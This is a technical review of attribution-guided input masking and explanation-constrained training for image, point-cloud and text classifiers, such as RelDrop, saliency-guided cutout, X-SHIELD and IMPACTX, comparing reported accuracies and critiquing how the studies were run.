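A training procedure can hide part of the input instead of switching off neurons. Gururaj and colleagues covered the most important part of an image and reported small but consistent gains in accuracy. Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, found that hiding the important part lowered accuracy, and that hiding an unimportant part was better on photographs.

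### Why hiding input removes more

Covering part of the input removes its information from every later layer, whereas information that dropout removes can still get through via other neurons. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, describe this as a major difference between dropout and Cutout, their method of covering a random square of the image. If a network recognizes dogs by their ears, zeroing one ear detector leaves other neurons that respond to the ear's outline or fur. With a blank square over the ear, the network can only guess at the ear from its surroundings. SGDrop, by contrast, deletes features after the encoder has processed the whole image.

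The removal has to cover a continuous region. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so deleting scattered pixels hides little.

Because the network gets no information from under the blank square, the square's size matters a great deal. DeVries and Taylor found that accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell until it was below that of a network trained without the square. The best square covered a quarter of the image on CIFAR-10 but only about 6% on CIFAR-100, where the network must distinguish similar classes such as maple, oak and willow. They also found it important to let the square extend past the edge of the image, which they attribute to some training images then staying mostly visible.

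Cutout began as a guided method. DeVries and Taylor saved the most active feature map for each image, enlarged it to the size of the image and, in the next epoch, hid every area where it was above average. This worked well, but hiding random fixed-size squares worked equally well and was simpler, so they dropped the guidance. However, the guided masks were based on activation, which shows where a network responds strongly but not necessarily what drives its prediction.

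### Relevance-driven Input Dropout

Gururaj and colleagues returned to guided hiding with Relevance-driven Input Dropout, or RelDrop, which uses layer-wise relevance propagation. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

1. The network processes the images, and a backward pass gives every pixel a relevance score, summed over the three colour channels.
2. The method selects each image for hiding with a probability of 0.5.
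3. In each selected image, it finds the pixel with the highest score and centres a rectangular block on it, with a random area and shape.
4. It fills the block with the average colour of the dataset.
5. The network trains on the resulting images with their original labels.

The block's height can be 0.3 to 3.3 times its width. In an image 224 pixels square, a block that hides 10% of the image can therefore range from a square of about 71 by 71 pixels to a strip of about 39 by 129. The largest block allowed hides 40% of the image. A square of that area would be about 142 by 142 pixels and could easily cover a whole object.

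The block sits at the peak of the map rather than at a random position, so it can move during training. If the network stops relying on a dog's ears and starts using its muzzle, the peak shifts and the ears become visible again.

Gururaj and colleagues compared RelDrop with Random Erasing, which covers a block in a random place, and with training that hides nothing. All three used the usual random crops and flips and started from networks already trained on the same dataset. The networks were trained for another 100 epochs on CIFAR and 50 on ImageNet. The researchers then tested the ImageNet networks, without further training, on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, and on ImageNet-A, which contains images that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

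| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Nothing hidden | 94.98 | 76.80 | 71.39 | 32.10 | 1.67 |
| | Random Erasing | 95.27 | 76.90 | 71.54 | 32.34 | 1.72 |
| | RelDrop | 95.70 | 77.41 | 71.91 | 33.15 | 1.91 |
| ResNet-34 | Nothing hidden | 95.63 | 78.84 | 76.84 | 36.18 | 3.95 |
| | Random Erasing | 96.10 | 79.33 | 77.04 | 36.07 | 3.97 |
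| | RelDrop | 96.30 | 79.56 | 77.64 | 37.17 | 4.05 |
| ResNet-50 | Nothing hidden | 95.41 | 79.01 | 79.19 | 37.85 | 8.37 |
| | Random Erasing | 95.63 | 79.72 | 79.45 | 37.88 | 8.69 |
| | RelDrop | 95.93 | 80.35 | 79.94 | 38.65 | 9.17 |
| ResNet-101 | Nothing hidden | – | – | 80.84 | 42.31 | 16.61 |
| | Random Erasing | – | – | 81.18 | 42.14 | 17.02 |
| | RelDrop | – | – | 81.74 | 42.75 | 18.08 |

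Random Erasing alone achieves about half of RelDrop's average gain on the two CIFAR datasets and a third on ImageNet. Choosing the erased region by relevance adds 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. (The paper's text gives RelDrop's gain on ImageNet as 0.93 points, but the figures in its table average 0.74.) On ImageNet-R, Random Erasing had no effect on average, while RelDrop gained 0.8 points. The reported improvement of 8.83% on ImageNet-A is relative to very low baselines and amounts to 0.65 points.

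Accuracy barely changed on a third shifted set, ImageNet-O. This set is designed to test whether a model can detect unfamiliar classes, so accuracy on it is hard to interpret.

The CIFAR figures are averages over three random seeds, but each ImageNet figure comes from a single seed. The results on the shifted sets come from the same ImageNet models, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. Some leads are also small compared with the variation between runs. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, RelDrop leads Random Erasing by 0.23 points, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.31. Still, RelDrop came first in all ten comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet, which would be surprising if it made no difference which part of the input was hidden.

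Tuning may explain part of this lead. Relevance propagation has a setting, ε, that stabilizes the scores and has no equivalent in Random Erasing. Gururaj and colleagues tried eight values of ε for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The best value clearly beat Random Erasing, and the worst roughly matched it.

### Removing points from three-dimensional shapes

Gururaj and colleagues also tried RelDrop on point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in space. Here they trained the network, PointNet++, from scratch on clouds of 1,024 points. Instead of covering a block, the method moves individual points to the origin, which removes their influence on the prediction. It does this to every point for which

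αv + (1 − α)R ≥ 1 − β

R is the point's relevance, rescaled from 0 to 1 within each cloud, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. The choice of points is random when α is 1 and depends only on relevance when α is 0, while 0.5 mixes the two equally. A higher β removes more points. The table gives accuracy in percent on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, averaged over three seeds. Without any removal, accuracy was 91.94%.

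| Choice of points | β = 0.15 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (α = 1) | 91.74 | 91.52 | 91.13 |
| Mixed (α = 0.5) | 92.41 | 92.30 | 59.73 |
| By relevance (α = 0) | 92.34 | 91.75 | 64.79 |

The mixed rule did best, but it beat no removal by only about 0.5 points, with standard deviations of around 0.4. On ShapeNet, a second set of objects, the mixed rule scored 98.79% at β = 0.15 and relevance alone 98.85%, compared with 98.73% for random removal and 98.22% for none. The advantage of mixing is clearer at β = 0.5 on ModelNet40, where relevance alone no longer helps.

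At β = 0.85, accuracy on ModelNet40 collapses under both guided rules but hardly changes under random removal. On ShapeNet, accuracy drops only two to three points under the guided rules, but accuracy averaged over categories falls from 98.0% to 85.4% when the guided rule uses relevance alone.

Gururaj and colleagues describe β as the fraction of points removed, which is true only of random removal. With relevance alone, β = 0.85 removes every point with a rescaled relevance of at least 0.15, which may be more or less than 85% of all points. At the same β, the mixed rule always removes points with a relevance of 0.3 or more, and removes points with zero relevance 70% of the time. The rules may therefore remove different numbers of points at the same β, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. But the guided rules also always remove all the informative points, while removing 85%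 of points at random leaves some of them in place.

Training with removal made the networks more robust to missing points. When Gururaj and colleagues deleted points from test objects, starting with the most relevant, the mixed model with β = 0.15 stayed 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network until about 40% of the points were gone. After heavier deletion, the mixed model with β = 0.5 was the most accurate. This robustness could be useful for incomplete scans, although the test was similar to the models' training.

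### The cost of computing maps during training

RelDrop takes 2 to 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training or Random Erasing, because every batch needs an extra backward pass. The comparisons used the same number of epochs for each method, so they don't show whether Random Erasing would match RelDrop with twice as many epochs.

Faster ways of computing the maps might reduce this extra training time. *KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also recomputes maps at every training step, but uses them to protect important regions from Cutout and similar methods. Full-size maps doubled the time per epoch for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 19 to 38 seconds. Computing the map on a half-resolution copy of the image cut this to 24 seconds, and computing it from an extra output near the start of the network cut it to 23. Accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the full-size version. However,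 these maps use plain gradients, and the shortcuts may not work as well with relevance propagation.

### A controlled test on malware images and photographs

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether an attribution map can improve Cutout, mainly for recognizing malware. A program's bytes can be treated as pixel brightnesses in a greyscale image, which an ordinary image network can classify. Their malware dataset, RawMal-TF, has 17 families with 1,000 samples each. For comparison, they repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100.

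They first trained a ResNet18 on the original images. This network was both the baseline and a fixed teacher that supplied the attribution maps for training new networks. The maps came from HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums the products across feature maps.

The experiment had four conditions: no cutout, a square in a random place, a square in an unimportant place and a square in an important place. For the last two, the procedure calculated the average map score inside every possible square, then picked one at random from the lowest 10% for an unimportant place or the highest 10% for an important one. The squares covered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. Each training set contained the original images plus four or eight copies of each with a square hidden, and these copies stayed the same in every epoch.

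Ebrahimi and colleagues ran every combination with three seeds, for 144 cutout runs and six baselines. The table shows the results with four copies, measured as the best percentage accuracy on held-out validation images in any of the 100 epochs. Without cutout, accuracy was 72.83% on malware and 62.65% on CIFAR-100.

| Area hidden | Malware: random | Malware: unimportant | Malware: important | CIFAR-100: random | CIFAR-100: unimportant | CIFAR-100: important |
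|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.87 | 70.94 | 70.66 | 62.76 | 62.88 | 60.80 |
| 10% | 70.88 | 71.02 | 70.42 | 62.26 | 63.51 | 58.85 |
| 20% | 70.62 | 71.08 | 69.68 | 59.47 | 63.05 | 54.07 |
| 30% | 71.55 | 71.43 | 69.54 | 53.98 | 59.95 | 47.26 |

On malware, every form of cutout lowered accuracy, with either number of copies. The best result, from random squares covering 30% of the image, was 1.28 points below the baseline. Hiding unimportant regions was sometimes slightly better than hiding random ones and sometimes slightly worse. Hiding important regions was worse on average at every setting, by 0.2 to 2 points.

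The map made much more difference on CIFAR-100. Hiding unimportant regions beat the baseline in six of eight settings, by at most 0.86 points. The true gain is probably smaller, because this best result of eight was selected on the same validation images used to measure it. Hiding important regions lowered accuracy more than random hiding did in every setting and with every seed, by 1.5 to 7.1 points on average. With eight copies and 30% hidden, accuracy fell to 45.62%, 17 points below the baseline.

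These results show that the maps found regions that mattered to the classifier on CIFAR-100. But much of the benefit of hiding unimportant regions comes from avoiding the damage done by random squares. At 30%, hiding unimportant squares was 6 points better than hiding random ones and still 2.7 points worse than no cutout.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a square of a malware image may hold structure that identifies the family, so hiding it destroys evidence. A low-scoring square may also fall on padding, where hiding has almost no effect. They did not measure how often this happened. For future work, they propose masks that follow the program's structure, such as the boundaries between code and data sections.

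The extra copies may themselves have done some harm. The experiment has no condition with four or eight unaltered copies, so it can't separate the effect of hiding from that of showing nearly the same image many more times per epoch. Fong and Vedaldi (2019) ran a similar control on ImageNet in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*. ResNet50 reached 76.01% accuracy when trained on each image four times per epoch, compared with 76.40% for ordinary training. The difference is small and comes from a single run with extra copies. However, that run still used random crops and flips. Ebrahimi and colleagues used neither, so the copies in their experiment were more alike.

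### Other tests of what to hide

Gong and colleagues also found that it helps to spare important regions. Their version of Cutout redraws the square until its importance score falls in the lower 60% of all possible squares. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1% and that of two larger networks by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Sparing important regions raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the square was 24 pixels wide, but lowered it slightly, from 95.3% to 95.1%, when the square was 8 pixels wide. Small squares rarely remove anything essential, so restricting their placement mostly reduces variety.

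When Gong and colleagues relaxed the rule to allow squares from the lower 80%, accuracy fell sharply. They didn't test a rule that deliberately hides the most important region, so their results support sparing important regions but don't directly contradict RelDrop.

Fong and Vedaldi tested such a rule. They hid the most important patch of each ImageNet photograph, 56 pixels wide or about 6% of the image, and put an intact copy of the photograph in the same batch. ResNet50 reached an accuracy between 76.21% and 76.57%, depending on which layer supplied the map. Hiding a random patch of the same size gave 76.72%, and training with two intact copies gave 76.40%. Each result with hidden patches comes from one run, so the differences could be noise, but there is no sign that hiding the most important patch works better than hiding a random one. Larger random occlusions worked better, and the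 best result, 77.25%, came from hiding six patches, each 84 pixels wide.

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares random masking with masking of salient blocks while training vision-language models to reason about images. Random masking again gave better results, and the proposed reason is that it hides enough information to be useful without removing a whole salient block.

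Hiding important input makes more sense when that input is a shortcut. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) uses gradients to find words that a sentiment classifier wrongly relies on, and masks them to improve its performance on unfamiliar kinds of text. On the hardest transfer, to the Sentiment140 dataset, the performance gap was 0.244 with guided masking and 0.261 with random masking. The standard deviations were 0.015 and 0.020, so the evidence that guidance helps is weak.

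This may also help explain why RelDrop's lead over Random Erasing was larger on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. If a network relies on photographic texture, hiding that texture could make it learn shapes that also appear in paintings. But when the highest-scoring region is the object itself, hiding it leaves an image that no longer matches its label. An attribution map doesn't distinguish these cases, because it shows which parts of the image the network uses but not whether it should use them.

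The quality of the map may also affect accuracy. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), training guided by Grad-CAM maps raised accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 89.50% to 90.04%. A more precise method, LIMA, reached 90.41%. For networks trained on ImageNet, a version that searches for regions whose removal changes the decision raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.63% to 34.77%, a larger gain than RelDrop's, though the training setups differ.

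### Why the results for important regions conflict

Both RelDrop and the cutout study test ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and include a random control, but their results conflict on whether hiding important regions is better than hiding random ones. The two studies also differ in many other ways.

| | Gururaj and colleagues | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the maps | The network in training, for every batch | A fixed teacher |
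| Attribution method | Layer-wise relevance propagation | HiResCAM |
| Position of the hidden area | Centred on the highest-scoring pixel | A square with a high average score |
| Starting point | Pretrained network | Apparently from scratch |
| Share of training images with a hidden area | About 50%, with new blocks each time | 80% or 89%, with the same squares in every epoch |
| Size of the hidden area | Random, up to 40% | 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% |
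| Random crops and flips | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy with nothing hidden | 76.80% | 62.65% |
| Important minus random, in points | +0.51 | −1.5 to −7.1 |

The difference may come from the source of the maps. With live maps, the hidden region can change once the network has learned to do without it. A fixed teacher map selects the same evidence for all 100 epochs, and Gururaj and colleagues had warned that persistently hiding the most informative features could stop a network from learning well. But using live maps isn't enough to make hiding important regions the better choice, since Gong and colleagues used live maps and gained by leaving those regions visible. No one has compared live and fixed maps with everything else held constant.

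A pretrained network has already learned many features of each class, so it may lose less accuracy than a network trained from scratch when the feature it relies on most is hidden. But training from scratch does not always lead to large losses. The point-cloud networks started from scratch and gained slightly from mild guided removal, and Fong and Vedaldi saw little harm when they trained on ImageNet. Neither result comes from a direct comparison of the two starting points.

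There is better evidence that fixed copies are a handicap. In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) altered each CIFAR-10 training image once and used the altered version in place of the original throughout training. Accuracy was lower than with clean images for almost every kind of alteration, and always lower than with fresh random alterations. The handicap may be smaller in the malware study, because Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the originals and added several copies.

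The random control also suggests that using fixed copies limited the gain. DeVries and Taylor trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without crops or flips and got 63.3%, close to the 62.65% of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Hiding a new random square, about 6% of the image, each time an image was shown then added 1.7 points. Ebrahimi and colleagues gained only 0.1 points with fixed copies and 5% hidden. DeVries and Taylor also trained for twice as many epochs and let squares extend past the image's edge, so the fixed copies may not explain the whole difference. Nor can the fixed copies explain why hiding important squares did worse than hiding random ones, because both methods used them.

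The difference in baseline strength probably does not explain the conflict either. Weak baselines usually leave more room for improvement. In DeVries and Taylor's test, adding crops and flips reduced the gain from hiding random squares from 1.7 points to 0.5. The weaker network of Ebrahimi and colleagues should therefore have gained more from hiding. No one has tested whether baseline strength changes the ranking of important and random regions.

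Another untested possibility is that RelDrop hides less of the important evidence. A block centred on one high-scoring pixel may miss most of the object if that pixel is isolated, while a square with a high average score is more likely to cover the object's main features. RelDrop also leaves about half of the images intact and often draws small blocks, so its success may depend on altering the images only mildly. The guided point-cloud rules similarly helped at β = 0.15 and failed at 0.85.

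So far, there is more evidence for sparing important regions when the hidden area is large than for hiding those regions. The main evidence for hiding them is that RelDrop outperformed Random Erasing by 0.2 to 0.6 points in networks that were already well trained.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test could train ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary crops and flips, starting half of the networks from scratch and half from pretrained weights. Each half would be divided among six conditions: nothing hidden, random squares hidden, and important or unimportant squares hidden using either live or fixed maps. All squares would have the same area, appear in the same share of the images and change every epoch. Every network would get the same number of updates, and one attribution method would produce all the maps.

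With five seeds, these 12 conditions need 60 runs. To test the effect of fixed copies, the experiment could add four conditions per starting point: unaltered copies, and copies whose hidden squares are random, important or unimportant and never change. This would bring the total to 100 runs, compared with the 150 that Ebrahimi and colleagues analysed. Final accuracy should be measured on test images that were not used to choose settings or the best epoch.

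If hiding important squares worked better than hiding random ones only with live maps, the fixed teacher would be the likely cause of the conflict. If it worked better only in pretrained networks, the likely cause would be the starting point. If it worked worse in every setting, the next step would be to try RelDrop's block placement and ε setting, since those would be the main remaining explanations for RelDrop's better results.

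## Penalizing the model when hidden features change its prediction

Cutout and RelDrop train a network to classify partly hidden images. Milder methods keep the ordinary loss on the full image and add a penalty when hiding part of the input changes the network's prediction. They usually hide the features that the attribution map ranks lowest, because a prediction should not depend on features that don't matter. None of these methods needs human annotation.

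### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, wanted to make attribution maps less noisy. They reason that if a map reflects what the network computes, irrelevant features should have gradients near zero. In an ordinary network, the gradients of background pixels often fluctuate instead. Their method repeats this loop for every batch:

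1. The network processes the inputs, and a backward pass computes the gradient of its output with respect to each input feature.
2. The method ranks the features by gradient and replaces the lowest-ranked ones with other values.
3. The network processes the masked inputs.
4. Gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the combined loss.

For an input x with label y and a masked version x̃, the combined loss is

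cross-entropy(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which was 1 in all their experiments. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities P and Q is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over the classes. It is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they become more different.

The method replaces masked pixels in images with random values within the range of each colour channel. In text, it replaces a masked word with a copy of the last high-ranked word before it, which worked better than deleting the word or using any of three other replacements.

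Ismail and colleagues claim that their method gives cleaner maps while preserving accuracy, but not that it raises accuracy. Their results, averaged over five runs, fit this claim.

| Dataset | Share of features masked | Ordinary training (%) | Saliency guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Photographs of 260 bird species | 50% | 96.6 | 96.9 |
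| Movie reviews | 60% | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 80% | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 70% | 90.3 | 90.7 |

The largest gain, on movie reviews, comes from a test set of only 200 reviews, so 0.9 points is about two reviews.

Results elsewhere vary more. Bertoin and colleagues gained about five points by using the method with ResNet50 on RESISC45, but when Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SaliencyDecor*, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

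The penalty also doubles the memory needed for each batch and slows training. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, and training needed slightly more epochs to converge, so total training time rose from about 47 minutes to 155.

### X-SHIELD and its symmetric penalty

Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera make the stronger claim that this kind of penalty improves both explanations and accuracy. Their method, X-SHIELD, also uses a gradient-based map to hide the least important features. It hides a much smaller share, usually between 3% and 15%, and measures the divergence in both directions:

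D = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

P is the prediction on the full image and Q the prediction on the masked one. Suppose there are two classes, and hiding some features lowers the probability of the first class from 0.9 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, the two parts are

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

and the penalty is about 0.27. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy on the full image is only 0.11, so in this case most of the loss comes from the change in the prediction.

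The penalty does not depend on the label, so it is zero for a network that makes the same wrong prediction on both versions of the image and for one that gives the same answer for every image. The cross-entropy term rules out such solutions.

Sevillano-García and colleagues trained two image networks, EfficientNet-B2 and EfficientNetV2-S, on seven datasets. X-SHIELD was more accurate than plain training in 13 of the 14 configurations, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average across all 14.

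They also ran a control, R-SHIELD, which applies the same penalty but hides randomly chosen features. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the six smaller datasets.

| Dataset | B2: plain | B2: random | B2: X-SHIELD | V2-S: plain | V2-S: random | V2-S: X-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.64 | 97.60 | 97.59 | 97.36 | 98.12 | 98.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.68 | 86.53 | 86.11 | 86.78 | 88.09 | 88.18 |
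| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 90.62 | 90.94 | 91.06 | 90.46 | 90.91 | 90.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.90 | 95.18 | 95.31 | 93.94 | 95.03 | 95.07 |
| Flowers | 90.76 | 92.54 | 92.47 | 92.44 | 94.02 | 94.21 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 90.32 | 90.81 | 91.28 | 92.59 | 92.48 | 93.35 |

Random hiding achieved 88% of X-SHIELD's average gain on these datasets. The remaining 0.1 points come from the pet photographs, since the average difference on the other five datasets is zero. Sevillano-García and colleagues count seven wins for X-SHIELD and five for R-SHIELD, although the accuracies in their table give eight and four. Their statistical test found no significant difference. They accept that the two methods perform similarly and recommend X-SHIELD because its explanations scored better on most of their measures.

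The press release for the journal version, TranSpread's *From opaque to accountable* (2026), reports the 13 wins and quotes the researchers calling the method "a win-win". It doesn't mention that random hiding was about as accurate. It says the method adds roughly 31% to training time.

### Choosing the share of features to hide

For the six smaller datasets, Sevillano-García and colleagues tried shares from 3% to 24% in steps of three percentage points and reported the best one for each network and dataset, though one reported result uses 27%. They set aside a tenth of the training images for validation but describe using these only to pick the best epoch. They compare the shares by accuracy on the test images, so they appear to have chosen the share using test data.

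This makes the gains over plain training look larger than they are. If hiding features had no effect and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of eight runs would still be about 0.4 points above a single run of plain training on average.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, reports test accuracy for training with randomly chosen features hidden. It covers all five shares of hidden features that were tried, using the same two networks and six datasets. The table shows the average change in accuracy from plain training over the 12 combinations of network and dataset.

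| Share hidden | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 2% | +0.48 |
| 5% | +0.33 |
| 10% | +0.28 |
| 15% | −0.43 |
| 20% | −0.84 |
| Best share for each combination | +0.75 |

Averaged over all five shares of hidden features, the penalty made no difference. More than half of the drop at 20% comes from one bad result on Fashion-MNIST. Hiding 2% in every combination gained about half a point, so hiding very little may have a real benefit, but picking the best share for each combination made the gain look 50% larger.

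In that version, the penalized networks also tended to do worse than plain ones on validation images, but their best results on test images were better. Sevillano-García and colleagues attributed this to better generalization. But the network does not train on either set, so a method that generalizes better should improve results on both. Choosing the share on test data would produce this pattern without real improvement.

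The comparison between X-SHIELD and R-SHIELD is less affected, because both report their best share.

ImageNet, the seventh dataset, avoids the problem because X-SHIELD used only one share there, 3%. Accuracy rose from 75.66% to 76.09% for B2 and from 78.87% to 79.89% for V2-S. The comparison with random hiding lists a different X-SHIELD score for B2, 75.86%, against 75.82% for R-SHIELD. For V2-S, both methods score 79.89%. The table lists R-SHIELD's share on ImageNet as 0, which may be a misprint. If it is correct, a network with nothing hidden also reached 79.89%, and the one-point gain for V2-S is variation between runs.

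### Learning to predict a teacher's maps

An added loss term can also use attribution maps without hiding any input features. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) adds a second branch to an image network and trains it to predict a teacher's attribution maps. Training has two stages.

The first stage is to train an ordinary classifier. SHAP then maps which parts of each training image count towards the correct class. This takes up to 2,000 model evaluations per image, or up to 100 million for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

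In the second stage, the classifier's feature extractor stays frozen. The new branch compresses each image into 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the SHAP map from them. A new final classifier receives these 512 numbers together with the features from the frozen extractor. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ · (mean squared error between the predicted map and the SHAP map)

At test time, the network needs neither SHAP nor the correct label. It classifies the image, and the decoder supplies an attribution map.

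Test accuracy rose in all nine combinations of network and dataset.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 67.96 → 70.65 | 36.23 → 39.49 | 52.59 → 55.86 |
| MobileNet | 94.63 → 96.27 | 76.72 → 79.37 | 91.07 → 95.79 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.06 → 98.38 | 87.88 → 89.06 | 98.76 → 99.00 |

These gains are mostly larger than X-SHIELD's, but the comparison doesn't control for the added parameters. The second branch has the same architecture as the original network except for its last layers, so the combined model is roughly twice as large as the baseline. Its final classifier also uses features from two separately trained extractors, and combining two networks often improves accuracy even when neither was trained on explanations.

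Setting λ to zero would provide the missing control. The combined model would keep its size, but the second branch would learn only from the class labels. Apicella and colleagues searched values of λ from 0.2 to 1.4 and reported no result at zero. Training the second branch on maps that belong to other images would be another useful control.

Some indirect evidence suggests that an extra branch is not enough. An earlier method from the same group also fed an encoding of SHAP explanations to the classifier through an added branch. It never gained more than 0.4 points in these tests and twice did slightly worse than the baseline. But its branch was trained differently, so this comparison can't show how much of IMPACTX's gain comes from the maps.

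### Why stability can act as a regularizer

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) notes that several studies had found higher accuracy after constraining a model's explanations, but no theoretical analysis had explained why. A simple model gives one possible reason why the masking penalty could have this effect.

Take a two-class model whose log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are a weighted sum of the features. Masking changes the log-odds by

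Δ = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the hidden features and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. In the two-class case, X-SHIELD's divergence equals the change in probability times the change in log-odds. For small changes, the change in probability is about p(1 − p)Δ, so the penalty is about p(1 − p)Δ².

Because Δ is proportional to the hidden features' weights, the penalty grows with the square of those weights. It resembles weight decay, a standard regularizer that adds the squares of all weights to the loss. The main differences are that the masking penalty applies only to the hidden features' weights and is strongest when the model is unsure, since p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5.

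If the low-ranked weights mostly fit noise in the training data, shrinking them should reduce overfitting. Hiding features at random spreads this shrinkage over all the weights, which may be why R-SHIELD works about as well as X-SHIELD. Real networks are nonlinear, but they behave roughly linearly over small changes.

### When low-ranked features carry signal

A feature with a small gradient is not necessarily noise. Suppose the log-odds are

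2x₀ + 0.2(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀)

and every feature is either 1 or −1. Each of the 20 weak features has a tenth of the strong feature's gradient, but together they can contribute twice as much. In one image, the strong feature is −1 and all the weak ones are 1. The log-odds are −2 + 4 = 2, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.88.

Replacing ten of the weak features with zero, their average value, lowers the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The symmetric penalty is 0.38 × 2 = 0.76, about six times the cross-entropy of 0.13. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the weak weights, but the model gets this image wrong if those weights fall below half their original size.

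Textures and other diffuse patterns can work like this, with many small pieces of evidence that matter only together. The ranking can also put a single important feature too low if the feature's effect has levelled off, because its gradient may be close to zero even though removing it would change the prediction.

Karkehabadi and colleagues say heavy masking hurt their method, which combines the masking penalty with a step that makes the network's internal features less correlated, because it removed evidence from the input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.12% with a quarter of the input masked to 94.75% with half masked, but rose to 94.96% with three quarters masked. All three results beat ordinary training, at 94.59%. These results only weakly support the claim that heavier masking does harm.

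In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) provide clearer evidence of a tradeoff. They train a second network to produce a mask for each image and fill the masked regions with noise that matches the image's average brightness and contrast. The classifier trains on both the masked and the full image, with a penalty for differences between its internal features for the two. Another loss term makes the mask hide much of the image. On a sample from ImageNet, the masks kept about half of the image.

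The table gives accuracy in percent for an ordinary ResNet-18 and for the new model, tested on full and on masked images.

| Dataset | Ordinary | New model, full images | New model, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| Lung CT scans | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.80 | 95.80 | 95.24 |

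Hiding parts of the image reduces accuracy most on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. When Formby and colleagues removed the term that forces the mask to hide parts of the image, the masks kept nearly all of it, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 74.9% for both versions.

Removing the consistency penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.8 points on full images and 1.9 points on masked ones. In this setup, the penalty recovered some of the accuracy lost to masking, but not enough to match ordinary training.

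Masking can raise accuracy when the hidden part is misleading. Formby and colleagues pasted ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds. The ordinary network mistook a jay on a beach for a sea lion, for example. Accuracy on these images was 57.2% for the ordinary network and 60.0% for the new model with masks, but only 57.3% for the new model on the full images. Nearly all of the benefit depended on hiding the background at test time too, because training with masks had not taught the classifier to ignore it.

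## Training the model to look where a target map says

The masking methods use no outside information about which part of a photograph is background. A target map provides that information, so training can penalize the network when its attributions fall in the wrong place.

### Penalizing gradients on irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put this penalty in the loss. For every training example n and input feature d, an annotator sets A to 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. The network then minimizes

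Σₙ cross-entropy(n) + λ₁ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · g_nd)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers. In the second, g_nd is the gradient of the sum of all the classes' log probabilities with respect to feature d. Multiplying by A keeps only the features marked irrelevant, and squaring penalizes large gradients of either sign. The third term is ordinary weight decay on the network's weights, θ.

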